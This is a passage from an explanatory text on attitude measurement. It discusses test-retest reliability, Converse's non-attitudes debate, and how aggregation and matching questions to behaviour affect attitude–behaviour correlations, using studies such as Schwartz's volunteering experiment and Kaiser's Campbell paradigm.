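| Correlation of waves 1 and 3 | Reliability | Stability between neighbouring waves | Source of the inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | .40 | 1.00 | Error only |
| .32 | .50 | .80 | Both |
| .16 | 1.00 | .40 | Change only |

In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera used the method on a knowledge test that 74 adults took once before and twice after training in family planning. A simple retest would not work because the training is supposed to change what people know.

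The method needs three assumptions. The least demanding is that reliability stays the same in all three waves, and Alwin and Krosnick got very similar results when they dropped it.

The method also assumes that errors are unrelated across interviews, which is false if people remember and repeat their earlier answers. Policy questions in Alwin and Krosnick's data had a reliability of .73 when all three interviews fell within about three months, but only .46 to .49 when the interviews were two years apart. Alwin and Krosnick attribute the gap at least partly to memory and consider the lower figures more accurate. But some real views may last months but not years. When interviews are two years apart, the method counts such views as error, although they might predict quite well what someone does next week.

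The remaining assumption is that attitudes in July depend on those in January only through those in April. It fails if an injury puts some members off exercise in the spring and they return to their old view by the summer. The correlation between January and July might then be .40 instead of .32, and the formula would give a reliability of .40 instead of .50. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* finds that even minor violations of this assumption can badly bias the reliability estimate, and that estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when attitudes are unstable.

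### Whether people have an attitude to report

Even when the assumptions hold, three interviews can show how much of the variation is error, but not whether the error comes from poor questions or from people who have no settled view. Political scientists have argued about this since 1964, when Philip Converse claimed in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that many survey answers express no real attitude.

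Converse's evidence came from an election study that had interviewed 1,132 Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if they had answered by tossing a coin. Party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on policy. The least stable answers concerned the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing. Converse thought many people had probably never considered this issue before the interview and would not think about it again until the next one.

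Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, explains why Converse ruled out real changes of opinion. The overall division of opinion had hardly moved, so a great many individual changes would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers four years apart also typically correlated as highly as answers two years apart, as in the first row of the table above.

Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model with two kinds of respondent. Some have a fixed view and always report it. The others have no view and choose a side at random, and their answers are called *non-attitudes*. If 65 per cent of people take the same side twice, the model implies that only 30 per cent have a fixed view. The other 70 per cent choose at random, and half of them, or 35 per cent of all respondents, take the same side twice by chance.

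On this model, everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been guessing, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. Converse found an almost perfect fit for the question on housing and electric power. The fit for the other questions was close enough to suggest that a small amount of real change had also occurred.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) estimated how vague the questions and response options were and concluded that vagueness explained nearly all the inconsistency Converse had found. Smith reports that Pierce and Rose, and later Erikson, also blamed the questions. Like Achen, they agreed with Converse that little of the inconsistency was real change.

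Converse defended his questions by arguing that the team behind them had written reliable questions on other subjects, and that politicians had given coherent answers to the same questions he used. Smith considers the point about politicians weak because Converse had not interviewed American politicians repeatedly, and the questions they were asked often differed notably from those put to the public.

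Converse's test of people who switched sides is also less decisive than it looks. Suppose everyone has a fixed view, but the question is so vague that each answer has a 23 per cent chance of being on the wrong side. The table compares this assumption with Converse's model, counting every answer as either for or against.

| Same side in | 30% have fixed views, 70% guess | All have fixed views, 23% of answers are wrong |
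|---|---|---|
| Two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| All three interviews | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| All four interviews | 39% | 36% |

With three interviews, the two explanations predict exactly the same results. Under both, half the people who switch sides between the first two interviews switch back in the third. This pattern is therefore evidence against real change, but it does not show that the switchers had no attitude. A fourth interview would make it only slightly easier to tell the explanations apart.

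### Evidence that could settle the argument

Stronger evidence would come from asking different kinds of people the same question, or asking the same people different questions. Alwin and Krosnick see the effect of schooling as support for Converse, because educated people have had more reason to think about politics. But reliability was only .54 among graduates in the studies with two-year gaps, and having no opinion is unlikely to explain nearly half the variation in their answers. Education also gives people practice with multiple-choice questions, which may help them cope with bad ones.

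Converse argued that people invent opinions because they think the interviewer expects them to have one. If so, offering a "don't know" option should remove some of the guessers and make the remaining answers more reliable. In a 1978 survey experiment that Smith describes, 22.4 per cent of respondents chose this option when asked to place themselves between liberal and conservative, compared with 4.7 per cent when interviewers did not mention it. Yet Alwin and Krosnick found no gain in reliability from offering it. Questions with a "don't know" option tended to be less reliable, although only three of their thirteen questions with seven answer choices lacked one. Converse also found unstable answers in his own panel, even though it had already used such a filter.

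Studies of political knowledge show that people often give opinions on subjects they know little about. Smith cites a survey in Champaign-Urbana in which 62 to 83 per cent of those who did not know a basic fact about an issue still gave an opinion on it. Some of them may have been guessing, but a person can firmly oppose higher taxes without knowing the current rate.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argued that averaging people's answers to several questions removes much of the measurement error and reveals stable opinions throughout the public, at least on broad areas of policy. In their view, earlier researchers had mistaken the noise in single questions for a lack of opinions, though other scholars remain sceptical.

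Averaging makes scores more stable under Converse's model too, which is a reason for caution. If 30 per cent of people have fixed views and the rest guess every time, answers to one question will correlate at about .30 between interviews when opinion is evenly divided. The averages of ten such questions will correlate at about .81, because the guessers' averages will collect near the middle of the scale. McNemar had noticed the same problem with Likert's scales, on which a completely inconsistent respondent gets a neutral score.

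To show that most people have opinions, researchers therefore need to find stable differences across most of the public, not only among a minority with strong views. Even then, people could lean consistently one way on economic policy in general and have no view on public housing. Smith argues that attitudes and non-attitudes lie on a continuum, and that by dividing people into two groups, Converse obscures the many whose opinions are weak or half-formed. Alwin and Krosnick likewise think both explanations can hold, since some questions can be vague while some respondents have no opinion to report.

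### Different causes need different remedies

If the manager's question is vague, she can rewrite it, label every response option, or average the answers to several differently worded questions. None of this will help if members understood the question but later changed their minds. She then needs to ask again closer to the period she wants to forecast, or forecast a shorter period.

If members have no view, better question wording cannot uncover one. The forecaster can look for these members by offering a "no opinion" option or by asking the same question twice, and then forecast their attendance from other information, such as their past visits.

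Including people who have no settled view makes the correlation misleading. Suppose 30 of 100 members have a settled view of exercise and their answers correlate .60 with attendance, while the other 70 answer at random. The correlation for all 100 will be about .18. The question's reliability is .30, so correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to .33. That is too low for the members with a settled view and too high for the others, whose answers do not predict their attendance.

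## Whether more reliable measures predict behaviour better

If random error keeps correlations between attitudes and behaviour low, a more reliable measure of the same attitude should predict the same behaviour better. Spearman's formula also gives the size of the improvement. Suppose researchers give people two scales of one attitude, A and B, and compare both with the same criterion, Y. The true correlation and the criterion's reliability are the same in both comparisons, so they cancel:

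corr(A, Y) / corr(B, Y) = √(rel(A) / rel(B))

If scale A has a reliability of .90 and scale B one of .70, A should correlate about 1.13 times as strongly with behaviour. If B's correlation with behaviour is .38, A's should be .43. A difference this small is hard to detect. If different people filled in the two scales, a study would need more than 4,000 people per scale for an 80 per cent chance of finding it. Other features of a study can also easily hide it. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, note that average correlations between attitudes and behaviour have ranged from −.20 in one study to .73 in another.

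### Several scales of one attitude

In 1967, Tittle and Hill measured students' attitudes to political participation with several techniques and compared how well each predicted the students' political behaviour. Besides Thurstone's and Likert's methods, researchers at the time commonly used three others. A Guttman scale orders its statements so that anyone who accepts a strong one should also accept the milder ones. On a semantic differential, people rate something between opposites such as "good" and "bad". In a self-rating, people state where they stand.

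Thomas, Nelson and Williams (1974), in *Attitude Scales*, list several studies, including Tittle and Hill's, in which Likert scales were both more reliable than the other scales and better at predicting behaviour. This is what we would expect if unreliable measurement limits prediction. However, scales built by different techniques usually contain different statements, so the better predictor may have done better because of its content rather than its reliability.

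Even within Likert's technique, choices about reliability change which statements a scale includes. Thomas and colleagues gave 352 students eleven statements about drug use and tried several rules for deciding which to keep. One rule kept all eleven because each separated the most favourable quarter of students from the least favourable. Another used factor analysis, which looks for statements whose answers rise and fall together, and kept only four, though either set would have been called a scale of attitudes to drugs.

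In 1973 Duane Alwin proposed a way to separate error from content when the same people complete several scales. His later version of the model treats the scales as *congeneric*, meaning that they all reflect one attitude but to different degrees and with different amounts of error. Two such scales correlate only because of the attitude they share, so

corr(A, B) = √rel(A) × √rel(B)

With a third scale, C, the reliabilities follow from the three correlations:

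rel(A) = corr(A, B) × corr(A, C) / corr(B, C)

The formula resembles Heise's, but it requires three scales instead of three interviews. Suppose A and B correlate .72, A and C .63, and B and C .56. The reliabilities are then .81 for A, .64 for B and .49 for C. If the true correlation with behaviour is .50 and the behaviour is measured without error, the three scales should correlate .45, .40 and .35 with it. If C also correlates .45, reliability alone cannot explain the result, and C must also measure something else related to the behaviour.

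When Alwin applied the later version to Tittle and Hill's data, he concluded that measurement error and real changes in attitude both bias attitude–behaviour correlations substantially. He also found that his 1973 model was based on some wrong assumptions about how the variables were connected, and he suspected further mistakes in the equations that linked attitudes at different times. The data therefore support the view that measurement error biases the correlations, but the estimated size of that bias depends on the model.

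### A real appeal, three or six months later

Real changes in attitude affect this test because they appear as unreliability in a retest. An attitude that has changed since the questionnaire will predict badly even if the questionnaire measured it perfectly at the time. Kelley and Mirer had already found some evidence of this in American presidential elections. Attitudes correctly predicted the votes of about 85 per cent of respondents, but among those who were torn or indifferent, the error rate rose by four percentage points with each doubling of the time between interview and election.

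*Temporal Instability as a Moderator of the Attitude-Behavior Relationship* (Schwartz, 1978) tested the effect of change directly. In autumn 1972, Schwartz's assistants paid undergraduates at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem about a dollar to fill in a questionnaire on social issues. One item asked them to imagine that the Institute for the Blind had invited them to read texts with blind pupils a few times a week. The students rated the moral obligation they would feel, on a scale from an obligation to refuse up to a strong obligation to agree. About three months later, the assistants gave the questionnaire to some of the same students again, and to others for the first time.

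About three months later, the students received a letter from the director of the Jewish Institute for the Blind asking them to visit on several afternoons and read to a pupil. It came with a stamped postcard for the reply. Schwartz scored each student from 0, for refusing or not answering, to 4, for committing to come regularly. Just over half the students scored 0, and 17 per cent scored 3 or 4 by agreeing to come at least once.

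Schwartz tried to prevent students from volunteering just to stay consistent with their earlier answers. The questionnaire had a different sponsor from the appeal, and only a tenth of its items were about helping. He also chose an act the students had not done before, so that their answers could not just reflect past behaviour. This made a strong correlation harder to find, because Tittle and Hill's work suggested that correlations would be weaker for acts that people do not repeat.

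The table shows how the answers about tutoring correlated with the volunteering scores.

| When students answered | Number of students | Correlation for answers six months before | Correlation for answers three months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both times | 141 | .13 | .26 |
| Six months before only | 59 | .13 | |
| Three months before only | 51 | | .47 |

Later answers predicted behaviour better in both comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast between .47 and .13 suggests. Both differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The .47 correlation comes from 51 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .22 to .66. Combining it with the .26 from the larger group gives a three-month correlation of about .32.

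The criterion is also limited because a postcard promising to come on Tuesdays is still a statement, even though it has consequences. The Institute contacted the volunteers, but not systematically enough for Schwartz to analyse who turned up.

### Error or a change of mind

Among students who filled in the questionnaire twice, the two answers about tutoring correlated .58. Schwartz also added up seven items about moral obligations to help, including the one on tutoring, to form an index of general altruism. The two sets of index scores correlated .65.

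To find out whether random error could explain this, he corrected the index's retest correlation for attenuation. The index had an alpha of .77 the first time and .82 the second, so the corrected correlation is

.65 / √(.77 × .82) ≈ .82

If the students' attitudes had stayed the same and only the measurement errors had differed, the corrected correlation should have been about 1. It was significantly lower, and Schwartz concluded that some students had really changed their minds. He considered the test conservative because alpha tends to understate reliability, which makes the corrected correlation too high.

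But alpha can also overstate reliability, because it counts a generous mood that raises all seven answers as part of the true score. If such moods made up about 14 per cent of the variation in scores, the reliability that matters for a retest would be about .65, and the corrected correlation would rise to 1. The calculation therefore can't separate a lasting change of mind from a passing mood.

The volunteering data help distinguish passing moods from real changes in attitude. A passing mood is as likely to distort the first questionnaire as the second, so it should lower both correlations with volunteering equally. But in the group that answered twice, the later answers predicted volunteering twice as well as the earlier ones. Real change explains this, because the later answers had less time to go out of date.

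Schwartz considered another explanation. The first questionnaire might have prompted students to think about helping and form a proper view, which the second then measured. If so, the second answers of students who took part twice should have predicted behaviour better than the answers of students who took part only once. If anything, they predicted it worse (.26 against .47).

The retest correlation also limits how much of the decline can be explained by attitude change. It equals the item's reliability multiplied by the stability of the attitude, and reliability cannot exceed 1, so the stability over those three months was at least .58. If earlier attitudes affect volunteering only through later ones, the six-month correlation should be at least .58 times the three-month correlation. That is at least .15 if the three-month correlation was .26, which is close to the .13 that Schwartz found,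 but at least .27 if it was .47, which is about twice what he found. Chance probably accounts for some of that larger gap.

### When the more reliable score predicted worse

Schwartz's data contain two direct tests of the idea that reliability improves prediction, and in both the more reliable score did worse.

For students who answered twice, he averaged the two answers about tutoring. The average correlated .21 with volunteering, compared with .26 for the second answer alone. Averaging cancels some random error, so if error were the only problem, the average should have predicted volunteering better than either answer alone. But half of the average came from an answer that was already six months old, and including this outdated information weakened the prediction more than reducing the error improved it.

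The seven-item index predicted volunteering even less well. Its correlations were between .04 and .14 in every comparison, although a sum of seven items should contain less random error than a single item. Schwartz suggests that the index left out considerations specific to tutoring blind children. A student may feel obliged to help in general but dislike reading aloud or have no free afternoons.

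His reliability figures support this explanation. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the alphas of .77 and .82 for seven items to about .32 and .39 for one. This is roughly the share of a typical item's variation that reflects the general attitude. Yet answers to the tutoring item correlated .58 after three months. If that item was typical, a good part of what stayed stable in its answers was unrelated to the other six items. This seems to have been the part that predicted volunteering, and adding up the items diluted it as if it were error.

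The gym manager could make the same mistake by replacing one good question about coming to her gym with twenty about healthy living. The longer questionnaire would probably be more reliable, but it could easily predict attendance less well.

### People whose attitudes stay the same

Reliability and stability can also differ between people. Schwartz added up how far each student's seven answers had changed between the two questionnaires and used the totals to divide the students into three groups. Among the 51 whose general attitudes had changed least, the later answer about tutoring correlated .47 with volunteering. The correlation was .26 among the 45 in the middle group and −.03 among the 45 who had changed most.

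Schwartz used seven questions on public policy from the same questionnaire to test whether the last group had simply filled in the forms carelessly. Students whose answers about helping shifted a lot were only slightly more likely to shift on policy (a correlation of .17), and stable policy views did not make volunteering easier to predict. The unstable students more often said they felt no obligation either way, in 20 per cent of their answers compared with 13 per cent. Some of them may have had no settled view to report, as Converse would have expected.

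In a related comparison, students who gave exactly the same answer about tutoring both times were not more predictable than those who changed it, contrary to what Schwartz had hoped. The correlation between answer and volunteering was .19 for students who gave the same answer. For those who changed it, the correlation was .32 for the later answer and .04 for the earlier one. Schwartz thought the division too crude to be informative, because 94 per cent of students had either kept the same answer or moved by a single point, and a small slip in marking the answer could put someone in the wrong group.

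Kraus's review of 88 studies also found that attitudes predict behaviour better when they are stable, held with certainty, quick to report, or formed through direct experience. However, these qualities tend to occur together, and cause and effect are hard to separate when the behaviour is familiar. Someone who has gone to the gym for years will have a stable, confident view of exercise and will also keep going out of habit.

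Glasman and Albarracín dealt with this problem by including only studies of attitudes that people had just formed. For example, participants tried unfamiliar puzzles or read arguments about introducing comprehensive exams at their university. They then reported their attitude and could act on it by playing with the puzzles or voting on the exams. Across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants, the average correlation between attitude and behaviour was .52.

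Attitudes correlated more strongly with behaviour in conditions where they were more stable. When Glasman and Albarracín compared conditions within the same research report, stability correlated .66 with the strength of the attitude–behaviour relation. *Accessibility*, which they measured by how fast people reported their attitude, correlated .40 with the strength of that relation. Accessibility made no clear difference in comparisons across reports, perhaps because laboratories timed the answers differently.

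These results are only indirect evidence about random error. Glasman and Albarracín measured stability by the standardised difference between a group's mean attitudes at two times, and that mean can stay the same while random error changes how the group's members rank. Only 19 of the 128 conditions had a measure of stability. Nearly all the studies took place in laboratories with students, and none left more than about two weeks between attitude and behaviour. The length of the gap made little difference within that range, which does not contradict Schwartz's findings over several months.

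Their analysis also shows that asking about an attitude can affect the attitude itself. People who reported their new attitude more than once could report it faster and acted on it more consistently. The average correlation between attitude and behaviour was .59 for them, compared with .48 for people who reported it once. Repeating a question can therefore improve a forecast both by averaging out error and by fixing the attitude in people's minds. Schwartz found no sign of the second effect, but his students could have forgotten the question over the three months that followed.

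### Averages over many studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action* (Schulze and Wittmann, 2003) lists the average attitude–behaviour correlations from earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The list includes work by Eckes and Six, Kim and Hunter, Notani, and Hausenblas and colleagues, who studied exercise.

| Meta-analysis | Number of results combined | Average correlation |
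|---|---|---|
| Eckes and Six | 396 | .39 |
| Kim and Hunter | 138 | .47 |
| Kraus | 88 | .38 |
| Notani | 19 | .21 |
| Hausenblas and colleagues | 16 | .39 |

The five meta-analyses share some studies, so their results are not independent. Still, four of the five averages are above Wicker's .30, and none of these figures is corrected for error.

Reliability cannot explain much of the variation between such averages. As in the gym example, making attitude scales with a reliability of .80 perfectly reliable would raise Kraus's overall average only from .38 to about .42. Matching the attitude measure to the behaviour seems to make a bigger difference. Glasman and Albarracín point out that their .52 is almost identical to what Kraus found in studies whose attitude and behaviour measures closely corresponded.

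Kraus also found higher correlations in studies where people reported their own behaviour. Self-reports may be more reliable than a single observation, but errors they share with the attitude measure can also raise the correlation without improving the forecast.

### The corrected average of .79

Kim and Hunter went further than the other reviewers. In 1993 they reported that the average correlation between attitudes and behaviour rose from .47 to .79 once they had removed what they called methodological artifacts. Attitudes would then account for 62 per cent of the variation in behaviour, up from 22 per cent. In a companion paper, they cited the corrected correlation as evidence of a strong overall relationship.

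Random error alone could produce a difference of this size, but only if the measures were quite poor. For a true correlation of .79 to appear as .47, the product of the two reliabilities must be about .35. If the attitude scales have a reliability of .80, the behaviour measures would need a reliability of about .44. That is plausible for single acts but too low for most behaviour that researchers record over a long period.

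Random error may not be the only artifact, however. The meta-analytic method that Hunter developed with Frank Schmidt also adjusts for other features of a study, such as scoring a graded behaviour as yes or no. Dividing people at the midpoint of a normally distributed measure lowers its correlations by about a fifth. If every study in the review had done this, a reliability of about .70 for the behaviour measures would explain the rest of the gap. Random error could therefore account for all of the rise between the two averages, or for considerably less.

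Schmidt and Hunter (1999) argue that researchers should correct for measurement error because it biases tests of theories. This is a good reason to correct if the aim is to learn how closely people's attitudes are related to their usual behaviour. However, when people report their own behaviour, the errors in the two measures may be correlated, and the correction may then inflate a correlation that was already too high.

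For forecasting, .47 is the relevant figure, because a forecaster has only the imperfect scores. Adjusting for yes-or-no scoring is even harder to justify when the behaviour has only two outcomes. For example, a campaign that wants to know whether a citizen will vote gains nothing from a correlation with a finer-grained tendency to vote.

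## How behaviour is measured and matched to the question

Random error could explain the whole gap between Kim and Hunter's two averages only if the measures of behaviour were quite unreliable, and a record of one act can easily be that unreliable. Suppose the gym manager notes only whether each member comes next Tuesday. A keen member misses it for a dentist's appointment, while a reluctant one comes because a friend offers him a lift. Like a test with one question, Tuesday's record reflects both each member's habits and whatever happened to that member that day.

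To reduce this kind of error, the manager has to observe more acts and combine them into one score, because a better questionnaire won't do it. Psychologists call combining acts in this way *aggregation*.

### Forty-four residents and eight months of behaviour

Weigel and Newman (1976) tested the effect of aggregation in a field experiment, reported in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town, using a scale that earlier work had shown to be reliable and valid. Over the next eight months, they gave each resident opportunities to do various things for the environment. One was to sign a petition, which Kallgren and Wood (1986) reused in a field study reported in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of attitude-behavior consistency*.

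Weigel and Newman found that attitude scores correlated only .29 on average with single acts, which is not quite statistically significant for 44 people. When they combined the acts into one index, the correlation rose to .62.

A short calculation gives the rise one would expect from adding up acts. Suppose there are k acts, each scored so that its variance is 1. Each correlates r with the attitude and p with every other act. The sum's covariance with the attitude is then k × r. Its variance is k + k(k − 1)p, because it contains k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of p. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

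corr(attitude, sum) = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × p))

For 14 acts that correlate .20 with each other, the expected correlation is .29 × √(14 / 3.6), or about .57. The observed .62 is slightly higher, but with 44 residents its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .40 to .77. Acts that correlated .16 with each other would give .62. Adding the acts together can therefore account for the result.

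The gain from adding more acts soon levels off. Using 50 acts that correlate .20 with each other, instead of 14, would raise the expected correlation with the attitude from .57 to .62, and no number of acts could raise it above .65. The gain is also smaller when the acts are very similar. If the 14 acts correlated .50 with each other, their sum would correlate only .40 with the attitude.

### Other evidence for aggregation

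Ajzen and colleagues describe a 1974 study in which Fishbein and Ajzen used a much longer list of acts. Participants completed several scales of attitude to religion and said which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. Most single behaviours had little connection with the attitude scores, but the total number performed correlated between .61 and .71 with them. With so many acts, very weak links can produce a strong overall correlation. If the 100 behaviours correlated only .05 with each other and an average of .16 with the attitude, their total would correlate .66 with it. Armitage and Christian (2003), in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, put the typical correlation in Wicker's review at .15, so his low correlations for single acts are compatible with a strong relation between attitudes and general patterns of behaviour.

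However, the participants reported their own religious behaviour. Anyone who wanted to look devout could have exaggerated on both lists, and adding up 100 answers would not remove the exaggeration. Weigel and Newman ran a smaller study but avoided much of this problem by giving people real opportunities to act.

Seymour Epstein made a similar case for personality in 1979. He found that people's behaviour on one occasion was a poor guide to their behaviour on another, but that averages became highly stable as he included more occasions. The averages were also easier to relate to scores on personality questionnaires.

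An index can improve prediction for reasons other than cancelling chance errors. In a study by Sivacek and Crano that Ajzen and colleagues describe, students gave their views on a proposed comprehensive exam. The researchers recorded whether they signed a petition against it, whether they volunteered to help the campaign, and how many hours they pledged. Attitude correlated .34 to .43 with these three acts and .60 with a scale combining them. By the formula above, an ordinary sum would reach .60 only if the acts correlated about .1 with each other. That seems too low, since students who did not volunteer presumably pledged no hours. The way the researchers built the scale may therefore explain part of the increase.

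In the same study, attitudes sometimes predicted single acts well. The correlations ranged from .60 to .74 among the third of students whom the exam would affect most, and from .24 to .42 among the third whom it would affect least.

### Why fourteen different acts are better than one act repeated

Ajzen and colleagues argue that aggregation does more than make the criterion more reliable. Thurstone pointed out that two people with the same attitude may express it in different ways, as when one admirer of the church gives money and another organises a picnic. A researcher who records only donations will wrongly conclude that the second person cares less, and recording donations every week for a year would not correct the mistake.

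To work out the difference, suppose that in an invented population 20 per cent of the variation in each act comes from people's general tendency to protect the environment, 30 per cent from lasting circumstances that affect only that act, such as living far from a recycling point, and 50 per cent from chance on the day. A general attitude scale is related only to the general tendency and correlates .29 with each act.

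Averaging leaves the covariance with the attitude at .29 but reduces the variance of the behaviour score. Repeating one act 14 times divides the chance part of the variance by 14, so the total falls to .20 + .30 + .50/14 ≈ .54. Observing 14 different acts once each also divides the part specific to each act by 14, so the total falls to about .26.

| Measure of behaviour | Reliability on repetition | Correlation with general attitude |
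|---|---|---|
| One act, once | .50 | .29 |
| One act, 14 times | .93 | .40 |
| Fourteen different acts, once each | .86 | .57 |

Measuring one act repeatedly gives a more reliable score than measuring a mixture of acts, but the mixture correlates more strongly with people's attitude to the environment. Much of the repeated act's reliability comes from people's circumstances, which have nothing to do with that attitude.

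Many early studies used single acts that represented the attitude poorly. In one that Ajzen and colleagues mention, researchers measured white participants' attitudes to Black Americans and recorded whether they signed a petition for longer library hours after watching a Black or white person sign or refuse. A participant's decision might well depend on how often they used the library.

The gym manager's turnstile already counts repeated visits, and attendance is what she wants to predict. Adding members' cycling and weekend football to her measure of behaviour would probably raise its correlation with their attitude to exercise, but she would no longer be predicting attendance. She should instead change her attitude question to ask about attending the gym rather than exercise in general.

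### Matching the question to the act

In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), Ajzen and Fishbein described attitudes and behaviour in terms of four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. In an example from Ajzen and colleagues, the action is enrolling, the target is a course for adults, the context is a nearby community college, and the time is when the course next runs. Under the principle of *compatibility*, a question and a criterion should match on all four elements, at the same level of generality. If a researcher does not care where people enrol, the question should not name a college.

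The manager's ten statements fail this test because they are about exercise anywhere and at any time. A member who loves running in the park will score high but may hardly ever use the gym. With a compatible question, the manager would ask her how good or bad it would be to work out at this gym at least twice a week over the next three months. In 1995, Terry and O'Leary asked a similar question about exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next fortnight. According to Ajzen and colleagues, the answers correlated .53 with the exercise people reported two weeks later.

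Ajzen and Fishbein reviewed earlier research and found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour only when the measures of each closely matched in at least target and action. Across the studies, the closeness of the match correlated .83 with the strength of the relation. But they were reviewing evidence for their own principle, and deciding how well a question matches an act requires judgement. Experiments that vary only the question are stronger evidence. Kraus combined eight such studies and found an average correlation of .54 when the question was about the behaviour itself, compared with .13 when it was about the object in general.

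### Attitudes to contraception and use of the Pill

Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, interviewed 244 married women in an American city three times over two years to test how much the choice of attitude question matters. They studied two behaviours, having a child and using oral contraceptives, and asked attitude questions that ranged from general to specific. According to the textbook figure summarising the results in Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior*, women's use of the Pill was related to their attitudes to the Pill and to taking it, but not to their attitudes to birth control.

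Armitage and Christian report that use of the Pill correlated .08 with general attitudes to contraception and .57 with the most specific attitude measure. The difference makes sense because a woman can strongly approve of birth control but use another method or want to become pregnant.

Habit may explain part of the .57 correlation. Women who were already taking the Pill at the first interview probably approved of taking it and carried on, so a question about their current use might have predicted later use equally well. The more closely a question describes the act, the harder it is to tell whether the answer reflects the cause of the behaviour or a report of it. This matters for explaining the behaviour, though perhaps not for forecasting it.

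Davidson and Jaccard also found that, even when the attitude question closely matched the behaviour, correlations were substantially lower over two years than over one. They were also lower among women whose attitudes had changed during the first year, and when the behaviour depended on events outside a woman's control, as having a child does. Education made no difference to how well attitudes predicted behaviour. This is consistent with Alwin and Krosnick's finding that educated people give more reliable answers, because the effect would be small. A rise in reliability from .46 to .54 would increase a correlation by only about 8 per cent, too little to detect in a sample of 244.

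### Why a poor match is not the same as unreliability

A poor match between the question and the behaviour lowers the correlation, as does an unreliable question, but better measurement reduces only the unreliability. If a member gives the same opinion of exercise every time the manager asks, the question is perfectly reliable, but the manager still can't tell from the answer whether the member prefers the gym or the park.

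The contraception correlations, .08 for the general question and .57 for the specific one, are too far apart for random error to explain. A measure's correlation with behaviour rises only with the square root of its reliability, so this sevenfold difference would require the specific question to be about 50 times as reliable as the general one. Even if the specific question were perfectly reliable, the general question's reliability would have to be about .02. Allowing for sampling error, the general correlation might really be as high as .20, but that would still require a reliability of no more than about .12. In Kraus's eight studies, the specific measures would have to be about 17 times as reliable as the general ones. Ordinary attitude scales have reliabilities far above .12, so the general and specific questions must have measured different things.

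Corey's study of cheating used a highly reliable attitude scale and gave students several opportunities to cheat by letting them mark their own tests. Armitage and Christian report that the correlation between attitude and cheating was only .02. If the true correlation were .50, unreliability alone could explain this result only if the measure of cheating had a reliability of about .002. More plausibly, a student's general opinion of cheating had little to do with whether he would add a few marks to a test he was about to fail.

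Good method may not guarantee a strong correlation. In *Environmental Attitude Behaviour Correlations in 21 Countries*, Wright and Klÿn (1998) compared people's green attitudes with their green consumption. They avoided the faults that researchers often blame for weak results, yet attitudes seldom explained more than 10 per cent of the variation in behaviour (a correlation of about .32). In some countries there was no significant relation. Bamberg and Moeser (2007) cite an earlier review of nine studies that found an average correlation of .38 between environmental attitudes and behaviour. Prices and the choice in local shops may explain some of the differences between countries, since they affect what people can buy whatever their attitudes.

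It is also unclear how much compatibility matters across research on health behaviour, much of which uses the *theory of planned behaviour*. This theory predicts what people do from their intentions, and their intentions from their attitudes, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. Hagger and Hamilton (2025), in *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, point out that meta-analyses of the theory had never tested whether closer matching produces stronger relations. Hagger is working on a preregistered meta-analysis of physical activity studies that will score each measure by how many of the four elements match.

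### Campbell's explanation and the cost of an act

Even when a question asks about the right target, acting may be harder than answering. Campbell's reply to LaPiere relies on this difference, since refusing guests is easier by letter than in person. He treated the two refusals as an easy and a hard question on the same test. The table shows what each combination of answer and act would mean.

| Refuses by letter | Refuses in person | Meaning on Campbell's account |
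|---|---|---|
| No | No | Little prejudice |
| Yes | No | Moderate prejudice |
| Yes | Yes | Strong prejudice |
| No | Yes | Contradicts the account |

On Campbell's account, only a proprietor who accepts Chinese guests by letter but refuses them in person is inconsistent. LaPiere's data could contain at most one such case, because only one establishment refused the couple. His results therefore fit Campbell's account but could hardly have contradicted it. They also fit the view that the guests mentioned in the letter and the actual couple were different targets, and that many proprietors had nothing against this couple.

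Florian Kaiser and his colleagues have turned Campbell's idea into a general method for measuring attitudes. In *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, Kaiser and Wilson (2019) infer a person's attitude from the burdens she will accept for its sake, such as effort, expense or other people's disapproval. Someone who mildly favours protecting the environment may recycle paper, while someone more committed may also cycle to work or give up owning a car.

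Campbell had proposed using a Guttman scale, on which anyone who performs a hard act must also perform every easier one. Real people do not behave so neatly, and an environmentalist who forgets to recycle one week would break the rule. Kaiser and his colleagues replaced it with the *Rasch model*, which predicts only how likely each act is:

log odds of the act = person's attitude − difficulty of the act

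The odds are the probability that the person performs the act divided by the probability that she does not. Suppose her attitude is 1 on this scale, recycling has a difficulty of −2 and giving up a car has a difficulty of 3. The log odds are then 3 for recycling and −2 for giving up the car, which correspond to probabilities of 95 and 12 per cent. A single attitude explains both probabilities, even though her behaviour may look inconsistent.

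*Environmental Attitude and Ecological Behaviour*, an early study in this line of work, used the Rasch model to build a scale of ecological behaviour that accounts for how hard each act is. Its participants were members of two Swiss transport associations with different ideologies. *Applying the Campbell Paradigm to Travel Behavior* (Taube, 2023) extends the same reasoning to transport. Environmental attitudes and the constraints of the transport system compensate for each other, so a better train service can get even people with weak environmental attitudes to leave the car at home.

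### Objections to the Campbell paradigm

Campbell worried that his argument was circular. If researchers infer a woman's attitude from her recycling, they cannot then use that attitude to explain why she recycles. Kaiser and Wilson propose measuring the attitude with one set of responses and using it to predict others.

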